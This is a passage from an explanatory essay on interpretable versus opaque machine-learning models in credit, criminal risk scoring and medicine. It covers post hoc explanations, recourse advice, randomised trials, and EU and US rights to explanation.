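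The most accurate models for tables now include large networks trained in advance on many other tables. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of such networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The altered networks did about as well as the originals on 55 datasets. A bank could use one to see which former borrowers counted most towards a refusal, but an opaque network would still have determined which borrowers resembled the applicant.

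These results matter for a rule Rudin has proposed, which would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which anyone deploying an opaque model must prove that no comparable readable model exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

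That would be very hard to prove. Billa and colleagues tested seven readable methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. A dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best on it either. A lender that tries one decision tree and finds it inaccurate has therefore shown very little. Rudin's weaker proposal seems more workable. It would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so buyers could see what the opaque model adds.

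### A readable model can also mislead

People who read a model can learn what it does and may still be wrong about the world. A short rule list trained on the pneumonia records described earlier might include a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors know how hospitals treat asthma and would probably notice the mistake. If the rule were about an unfamiliar protein instead, they might accept it.

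In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) gives a conditional defence of readable models in medicine, but some of the difficulties he raises apply to these models too. Many diseases have no known biomarkers, and it can be hard to tell whether a relationship between two variables is causal or spurious. In such cases, doctors lack the knowledge they would need to check even a readable model.

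The Rashomon effect makes this worse. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time in the FICO data and measured how much each model's errors grew. For logistic regression, the error measure rose by 23 per cent when they scrambled the share of available credit in use, and by 2 per cent when they scrambled the number of recent credit enquiries. For the additive model, the increases were 0 and 8 per cent. Both models are readable and about equally accurate, yet a reader could conclude from the first that borrowers default because of heavy card debt and from the second that they default after shopping around for credit. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, also emphasises that models with the same test accuracy can process the data in substantially different ways.

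Rudin agrees that no single accurate model reveals the causes of an outcome, and recommends studying causes by other means. The objection therefore applies when a lender relies on a readable model to tell customers how to become better borrowers, but not when it uses the model only to make predictions.

A court faces a similar danger. The three rules predict *arrest*, which depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. If officers watch young men more closely, the first rule will be accurate partly for that reason. Its simplicity may make it look like common sense about young men, but also gives a defence lawyer something specific to challenge.

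### Trials in place of reasons

Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain, and they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it does so. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that hospitals should likewise judge AI by the evidence that it works, even if no one can explain how.

As Grote summarises the argument, medicine and machine learning both produce powerful tools before anyone understands the causes involved. Because causal knowledge is so incomplete, explanations of why a treatment or a model works are often misleading. Patients need evidence of benefit, preferably from randomised trials. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 2,000 patients to care with or without an AI model. The two groups will be similar on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, so a clear difference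 in survival is good evidence that using the model caused it. A hospital that accepts this evidence for a drug but demands an explanation of how software works internally is applying a double standard.

London also wants trials to measure patients' health as well as diagnostic accuracy. This is an advantage over most of the evidence for readable and explained models, because a more accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it or if the extra tumours it finds would never have caused harm.

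Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend a related view, but put more weight on how people build and check a model. In Grote's account, they base trust on verification and validation, on tests of how well the model copes with changed conditions, on its past successes and failures, and on expert knowledge. They allow that transparency might be an additional safeguard. Grote complains that they do not say how much of each is enough. They define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very poor predecessor would count as reliable.

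His main objection to London is that trial results may carry over to other hospitals less reliably for a model than for a drug. A drug tested on a representative group of patients is often effective elsewhere, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or the patients differ. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development, but when clinics in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many images impossible to grade.

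This shows that one trial is not enough, but it is a weaker argument for explanations, because no account of the model's weights would have revealed that a clinic in Thailand had bad lighting. Staff had to try the model there to find out. London's supporters could therefore accept the example and ask every hospital to run its own test before relying on a model and to keep checking the results. That would be expensive, and a small hospital might take years to see enough cases of a rare disease for its test.

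Individual patients are a harder problem. Suppose a model was right about 950 of the 1,000 patients in a trial, but only three of them had a metal implant near the lung. A doctor can learn almost nothing from the 95 per cent figure about the next patient with an implant. Drug trials have this limitation too, but doctors often know enough about a drug to recognise an exception. For example, if the liver breaks the drug down, they will be careful with a patient whose liver is failing. With an opaque model, they may have no idea which unusual features matter.

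Regulators have largely followed the medical approach. Grote notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats AI models as medical devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray equipment. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe the data they used, report performance for different groups of patients and plan how to monitor a model after its release. American law also exempts some advisory software from regulation as a device, but only if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

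In June 2025 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that clinical AI tools should be explainable as well as backed by data on safety and efficacy. It wants an independent body, rather than the developer, to judge whether a tool is explainable. This is sensible because developers can easily produce explanations that look convincing. But if that body checks only whether doctors find the explanations clear, it will approve clear explanations that are false.

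### Which errors matter for which job

Someone can defend post hoc explanations as useful while accepting that they are poor substitutes for a readable model or a trial. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, the published version of the paper by Hatherley and colleagues, argues that approximate explanations improve users' functional understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments described earlier give little support to the claim about accuracy, since explanations on average added almost nothing to what people gained from the predictions. But explanations may still be useful to developers even if they do little for busy doctors.

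The philosopher Uwe Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes a similar case for AI in science. He suggests that the faithfulness required of an explanation may depend on the stakes, and that scientists and developers should decide together how much is needed. Like Hatherley and colleagues, he points out that people trust human experts without being able to inspect their reasoning. He would extend similar trust to developers who have tested their explanations in several ways, such as by masking the features they highlight to see whether the model does worse.

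Sullivan's advice to start from an explanation's purpose can make this more specific. The same mistake may be harmless in one job and serious in another:

| Job | Mostly harmless error | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Blaming a feature that turns out not to matter | Missing a shortcut that nobody suspects |
| Auditing for bias | Getting the size of an effect somewhat wrong | Hiding the influence of race, or of something that stands in for it |
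| Checking one diagnosis | Drawing the edge of a highlighted area imprecisely | Highlighting a real sign of disease that the model did not use |
| Justifying a sentence | Rounding a factor's contribution to the risk score | Naming a factor that did not affect the score, or omitting one that did |

Errors in explanations matter least in debugging, because developers can check every suggestion. Peters describes a cycle in which developers use SHAP to find features with little influence, remove them, retrain the model and run SHAP again. Suppose SHAP wrongly ranks a patient's blood pressure as unimportant. The retrained model will do worse on the test cases, and the developers can put blood pressure back after losing an afternoon. It is more serious if the model relies on a shortcut that the explanations never show, because nobody will think to test for it, so debugging can't replace trials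 in new hospitals.

Auditors have less room for error because the company they audit may want to mislead them. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognises the artificial applications LIME and SHAP create, and ignores race only for those. The explanation would then correctly describe how the model treats the test cases, while real applicants still faced discrimination. An explanation can also mislead auditors when nobody intends it to, as ProPublica's linear model may have done when it gave weight to race. Auditors should therefore use explanations to decide where to look, and base their findings on the model's decisions about real people. If the model refuses equally creditworthy applicants from one group more often, that is a problem whatever an attribution chart shows.

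A doctor checking one diagnosis has only a few minutes and usually can't rerun the model. If a saliency map highlights the hospital's printed label, the doctor has good reason to look again. If it highlights a suspicious shadow, the doctor learns much less, because the map doesn't show how the model used the shadow. Explanations are therefore more useful here as a reason for doubt than as a reason for confidence, but people often treat them as a reason for confidence. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, even explanations that pointed to irrelevant features did little to protect clinicians from the model's errors.

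An explanation used to justify a prison sentence has the least room for error, because it becomes part of the reason for taking away someone's freedom. Suppose a chart shows a judge that a defendant's high risk score came from unstable housing, but omits two earlier convictions that also raised it. The judge may add time for the convictions without realising that the score already includes them. Even if such charts were right for 95 defendants out of 100, that would not justify how the other five were sentenced. Rudin's position is strongest here, especially since a few rules seem to predict arrests about as well as COMPAS does. Accuracy cannot settle the separate question of whether a court should lengthen anyone's sentence because of a predicted arrest.

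### One mammogram

A radiologist who sees a mass on a mammogram has to decide whether the patient needs a biopsy. Nobody can reduce the image to three rules. For such cases, Rudin proposes a network that she and colleagues, led by Alina Barnett, published in 2021. It compares parts of the new image with typical examples from earlier patients and bases its prediction on the similarities. Radiologists had marked the edges of the masses on some of the training images, and training penalized the network for using irrelevant areas. The radiologist can see that the network classified this mass as suspicious because its edge resembles the ragged edge of an earlier one, and can disagree.

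Grote calls this *moderate* interpretability because most of the model is still a deep network. A radiologist can see which examples the model used, but not everything that made it treat two edges as similar. Grote reports that radiologists scored 0.91 at separating malignant from benign masses, and the network about 0.84. This means that, given one mass of each kind, the radiologists would rate the malignant one as more suspicious about 91 times in 100, and the network about 84 times. Grote finds it unclear how well an unconstrained network would have scored.

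Suppose the opaque network misses 10 of 200 cancers and the readable one misses 16. If radiologists catch 4 of the opaque network's 10 misses, 6 cancers go undetected. To do equally well with the readable network, they would have to catch 10 of its 16 misses. They might do so if the comparisons make its mistakes easy to recognise, but a hospital can't assume that.

London would settle the matter with a trial. The hospital would assign patients to one system or the other, count the cancers found and the unnecessary biopsies, and follow the patients long enough to learn what the radiologists missed. The trial would test each system together with the radiologists using it, including whether the readable network's comparisons helped anyone. It should use the hospital's own machines. Even then, the hospital would learn little from the results about a patient whose earlier surgery left a scar that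 resembles a tumour. A radiologist with the readable network might notice that the network was comparing the scar with a cancer.

A defender of post hoc explanations would add saliency maps to the opaque network, mainly for the people who maintain it. Before the trial, they could use the maps to look for scans where the network seems to rely on a label or the edge of the film, then cover that area and run the network again. During the trial, the hospital could send a scan to a second radiologist if the map highlights healthy tissue. It should not give the patient the map's highlighting of her mass as the reason she needs a biopsy. If the opaque network finds clearly more cancers in the trial without causing many more needless biopsies, the hospital has good reason to prefer it. The radiologist can still tell the patient what is visible on the scan. If the two systems do about equally well,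 the readable one is better because it gives the radiologist a chance to recognise the patient with the scar.

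## What is owed to a person whom a model has judged?

A patient who doubts a radiologist can take the same scan to another doctor. A refused loan applicant usually has only a letter, and a defendant whom a program rates as high-risk may have only a number. They may want to know why the decision went against them, what grounds they have for contesting it, or what they could change to get a different result. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to meet all three needs. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, point out that one counterfactual may not meet them all, because a model can base its output on something the person cannot change.

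Suppose a lender gives points for each part of an application and approves anyone with at least 60. One applicant has 52, after losing 30 points for being born abroad and 10 for an unpaid credit card. The lender could truthfully make any of these statements:

| Statement | Does it say why? | Grounds to contest? | A way to change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Being born abroad cost you 30 points." | Yes, it gives the largest influence | Yes, discrimination | No |
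| "If you had paid off your card, you would have got the loan." | Only in small part | No | Yes, if nothing else changes |
| "Your place of birth and your card debt lowered your score." | Yes, but without the sizes | Yes, discrimination | Only a hint |

Developers of recourse software usually rule out changes that nobody can make, so their software would produce the second statement. The applicant might pay off the card, get the loan and never learn that the lender penalizes people born abroad. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that such advice can make people think a decision depended on things under their control when it largely depended on a trait such as race. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien cite counterfactuals for a simplified model based on COMPAS data, where the changes that would have reversed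 the risk category often included a change of race. Excluding race from those counterfactuals would make the advice more practical but remove the evidence of bias.

Defendants, by contrast, cannot change their age or past convictions before a hearing, so advice on how to improve a risk score is of little use to them. But a list of the recorded facts behind the score might let a lawyer spot a conviction that belongs to someone else.

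Sullivan and Verreault-Julien conclude that recourse is a matter of recommendation, not explanation. Sullivan later added that a recommendation may leave out the main reason for a decision, as long as nobody presents it as the explanation. That works only if somebody also gives the applicant the explanation. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) are more critical of recourse. Explanation methods are flexible enough that a company can show people only the explanations they will find agreeable, such as "pay off your card" rather than "you were born in the wrong place". Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would put understanding first, which for the lender in the example would mean adding one sentence to the letter.

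### What happens when someone follows the advice

To tell people how to reverse a decision, a lender has to predict what their whole application will look like after they act. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a lender that requires a person's salary plus five times their bank balance to reach $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so their total under this formula is $200,000. Software that changes one figure at a time would recommend a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

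However, people in this applicant's position save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise also increases their balance. The table shows the effect of this. It also shows a less fortunate case that Karimi and colleagues do not discuss, in which the applicant has to move house for a better job.

| What the applicant does | Salary | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
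| Gets $25,000 more and keeps the same balance | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Gets $10,000 more and saves 30 per cent of it | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |
| Gets $25,000 more but spends $5,000 on moving | $100,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Following the software's advice takes a raise two and a half times as large as a saver needs, and the advice doesn't help the person who has to move. But the counterfactual behind it is true, since the applicant would have got the loan with a salary of $100,000 and the same balance.

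In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) give an example in which the error can be much larger. Their lender requires income to exceed spending by a fixed amount. Suppose this amount is $1,000 a month and the applicant's income exceeds their spending by only $500. If spending stays the same, an extra $500 of monthly income is enough. But if the applicant spends a share α of any extra income, the raise has to be 500/(1 − α) dollars. This comes to $1,000 for someone who spends half of the extra income and $2,500 for someone who spends four-fifths of it. Someone who spends all of it can never qualify through a raise.

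No analysis of the lender's model could reveal α, because α describes the applicant's habits. Sullivan therefore thinks that different idealizations are acceptable for understanding a model and for recourse. Software that explains the model can leave out the connection between income and spending if the model leaves it out too. The same simplification can make advice wrong, because advice also has to be accurate about the world.

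Lenders seldom know these causal connections well. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that without the true causal equations, nobody can guarantee that a recommendation will work. They propose looking for actions that will probably work, given what the lender knows. An honest lender would then write something like "this would succeed for about eight in ten people like you", which is less reassuring than a single salary figure but much more accurate.

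The outcome of a second loan application is also uncertain because circumstances can change between attempts. Plečko and colleagues compare reapplying to resitting an exam. A student who failed may get help from the teaching assistants before trying again. Their ability will be about the same the second time, but their sleep and stress may differ. Earlier methods ignored such changes and estimated how the student would have done the *first* time with the extra help. Plečko and colleagues show how to make better estimates from records of the same people before and after they acted. A lender could collect such records from people who reapply, although these people may be more confident or better off than those who give up.

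The lender may also have retrained its model by the time the applicant returns. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had changed. This would protect applicants from changes in the model but not necessarily from changes in their own lives, such as a new job, which shortens their time with their current employer. To be useful, the promise would also have to list what must stay the same.

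### Good advice for whom?

Advice can also help a person get a better prediction without improving what the model was supposed to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2023) gives the example of a model that estimates a person's risk of having Covid partly from their symptoms. Someone who takes cough drops may get a lower risk estimate and still be infected. Similarly, a loan applicant might borrow money from a relative to raise their bank balance for a week.

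Sullivan and Verreault-Julien see no obvious problem with this from the applicant's point of view, since people who game a system may get something they value. This argument is more convincing for a job or a university place than for a loan. If the model was right about the risk, a borrower who tricks it may end up with a debt they can't repay.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien judge recommendations by what people are really free to do, given their money, health, duties and surroundings. This is the *capability approach*, which the economist Amartya Sen first developed. Two loan applicants might both hear that they need more work experience, but one cares for a parent and can't work longer hours. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien therefore want lenders to offer several routes to approval that differ in how much time and money they take. In a survey they cite, only 16 of 60 recourse algorithms tried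 to produce varied options.

To choose the best way for an applicant to qualify for a loan, a lender would need to know about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender that wanted to respect people's choices would have to intrude on their privacy. The lender also has its own interests, and could tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan without saying how to get a lower rate.

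One alternative is an online tool that lets applicants change their own figures and see the result. They could then use what they know about their lives without sharing it with the lender. It would also let them answer the "what if" questions that philosophers use to test understanding. But Barocas and colleagues warn that enough of these results would reveal the model, so lenders have a commercial reason to limit them.

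### The moral case for a right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2021) argues that institutions owe people explanations whether or not the law requires them. She bases this on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, roughly the ability to understand decisions about oneself and act on one's own behalf. For example, if the police arrest someone under unpublished laws without saying why, that person cannot mount an appeal and could not have known how to avoid arrest.

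This interest matters most in institutions where some people have power over others who can't easily leave. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* mentions automated systems that wrongly flagged families in Japan for child abuse investigations and denied food subsidies to poor residents of the Indian state of Telangana. These people could not switch governments the way a dissatisfied customer can switch phone companies.

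Vredenburgh argues that opacity seriously threatens informed self-advocacy, and that to protect it people need both a *causal* explanation of which rules and facts led to the decision and a *normative* explanation of what justifies those rules. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to both because their interest in informed self-advocacy is important enough and the burden of protecting it is tolerable.

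In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that explanations sometimes serve important moral purposes, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The food subsidies show why it might be poorly targeted. A family that wrongly lost its rations most needs an official who can correct the record and restore the food that day. An accurate explanation of the software would help them little if nobody could act on it.

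Feasibility is a more serious problem for Vredenburgh. People can defend themselves with an explanation only if it is true and they can check it. An institution can easily provide such an explanation if it has fixed its criteria in advance, as with a published income limit for a benefit. But sometimes nobody knows in advance what to look for, and the most accurate method may be one whose criteria nobody can state. Suppose an opaque system wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 qualified people, and the best system with checkable reasons rejects 8. A right to explanation would then lead to three more wrongful rejections for every 100 qualified people.

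How much this matters depends on whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones. In lending, readable models have matched opaque ones on the available data, so they seem to lose little or no accuracy, and Vredenburgh's argument is strong there. In other settings, the institution would have to measure the loss. Even where readable models are less accurate, some people might reasonably prefer a slightly higher risk of a mistake they could discover and challenge to a lower risk of one they could not.

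### How much may a justification leave out?

The case of the lender that deducts 30 points for a foreign birthplace shows that a decision can have one of Vredenburgh's two kinds of explanation without the other. The deduction caused the refusal but does not justify it. High debts do not justify the refusal either if the model never considered them, even though they might be a good reason to refuse a loan.

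Fleisher therefore holds that a justification must cite the actual reason for the decision, in terms the person can understand. He adds that looking for this reason may reveal that the decision had no good justification, which can help people whom an institution has treated unjustly. But we can't tell from evidence about the model and borrowers whether the lender *ought* to use a given fact. Even if people born abroad did default more often, that would not make the deduction fair.

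Fleisher also defends idealized explanations, so he cannot require a justification to describe everything the model does. The lender could round 29.6 points to 30, or leave out a feature worth half a point. It could describe a complicated model as adding up points, if that is accurate for this applicant and the changes that matter to them. None of these distortions would prevent the applicant from making a complaint they could otherwise have made.

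On Strevens's account, an idealization may not omit the applicant's place of birth, because it made a difference to the outcome. Without the deduction for it, the applicant would have had 82 points. Potochnik allows people to leave out real causes that do not bear on their purpose, so a lender might defend the omission by saying that its purpose was to give useful advice. But a justification is meant to show applicants that the lender treated them properly, and to judge that, they need to know that their place of birth counted against them.

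Sometimes no short justification is accurate. Suppose an applicant falls 8 points short because 16 features each lowered their score by half a point. "Insufficient income" would be partly true, since income is one of the 16, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that income was the problem. It would be better to say that no single factor decided the outcome and that the application was slightly weak in many areas. This is less satisfying than a single reason, and an explanation method that always displays its top feature would never produce it.

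### European law

Since 2018, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) says it is contested whether a true right exists, and reads the GDPR as mainly entitling people to information about how such decisions are made.

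In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22). The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the customer has to be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision. The Court suggested that a company might only need to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

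An approximate explanation could meet this standard. The Court practically requires companies to simplify, since it rejected the full formula as an explanation. But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that played no part in the assessment. A counterfactual that the company has checked on its model fits the Court's suggestion well. A SHAP chart fits less well, because its shares do not show how the result would vary.

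A true counterfactual could still be an inadequate explanation. An applicant born abroad who is told "If you had paid off your card, you would have got the loan" learns how one change would have affected the result, but learns little about the principles the lender applied and gets no means of contesting the largest deduction.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a narrower right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, employment and essential services. It applies only where the GDPR does not already give the person a right to an explanation. Article 86 can still matter because it does not require software to have made the decision alone. If a bank employee genuinely makes the decision, using a credit score as one consideration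 among several, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not apply.

Under Article 86, the organisation using the system must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This leaves more room for approximation than the Court's standard. A bank could say that the score counted for about half of its decision and that the applicant's debts were the main reason for the low score, without describing how the model combined its inputs. It would have to mention the applicant's place of birth if that was a main element. But the bank may not know that it was if it bought the model from another company and received only the scores.

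Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems in the Annex III areas as high-risk, to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 relies on that classification, so postponing it would delay the right in practice even if the article's own date stayed the same.

### American credit law

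American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B sets out the details. Barocas and colleagues quote its central requirement, that a lender "must disclose the actual reasons for denial" and may not leave out any principal reason. Lenders usually give no more than four reasons.

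These duties remained in force in 2026. The Act itself requires specific reasons, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cannot remove that requirement by changing Regulation B, which it administers. The bureau's November 2025 proposal dealt mainly with what counts as discrimination and did not change the rule on reasons. The proposed changes would, however, make it harder to challenge a model that applies the same rule to everyone but refuses one group more often.

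The American rule strictly controls which reasons a lender gives but allows vague descriptions of them. A lender may cite "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. The official commentary also suggests more than one way to find the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants.

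These methods can rank an applicant's shortfalls differently, and the lender could defend either order. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 15 for debts. People who only just passed average 28 and 20, so the applicant is 8 points behind them on income and 5 behind on debts, and income ranks first. All applicants together average 24 and 25, so the applicant is 4 points behind that average on income and 10 behind on debts, and debts rank first.

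If a lender's model simply adds up points for each feature, a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average for all applicants. An American lender that used SHAP on such a model would therefore be following a method that regulators suggested in 1985. If the model is opaque and its features interact, Shapley values no longer have this simple meaning, and the lender would have to check that the features at the top of the SHAP chart were the principal reasons for the decision.

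An approximate explanation can therefore satisfy the American rule if it identifies the right factors, even if it gives little detail about how they affected the decision. Advice alone cannot satisfy the rule. A lender that deducted 30 points for a foreign birthplace and 10 for a credit card would have to name the birthplace in its letter, and the applicant could show that letter to a lawyer.
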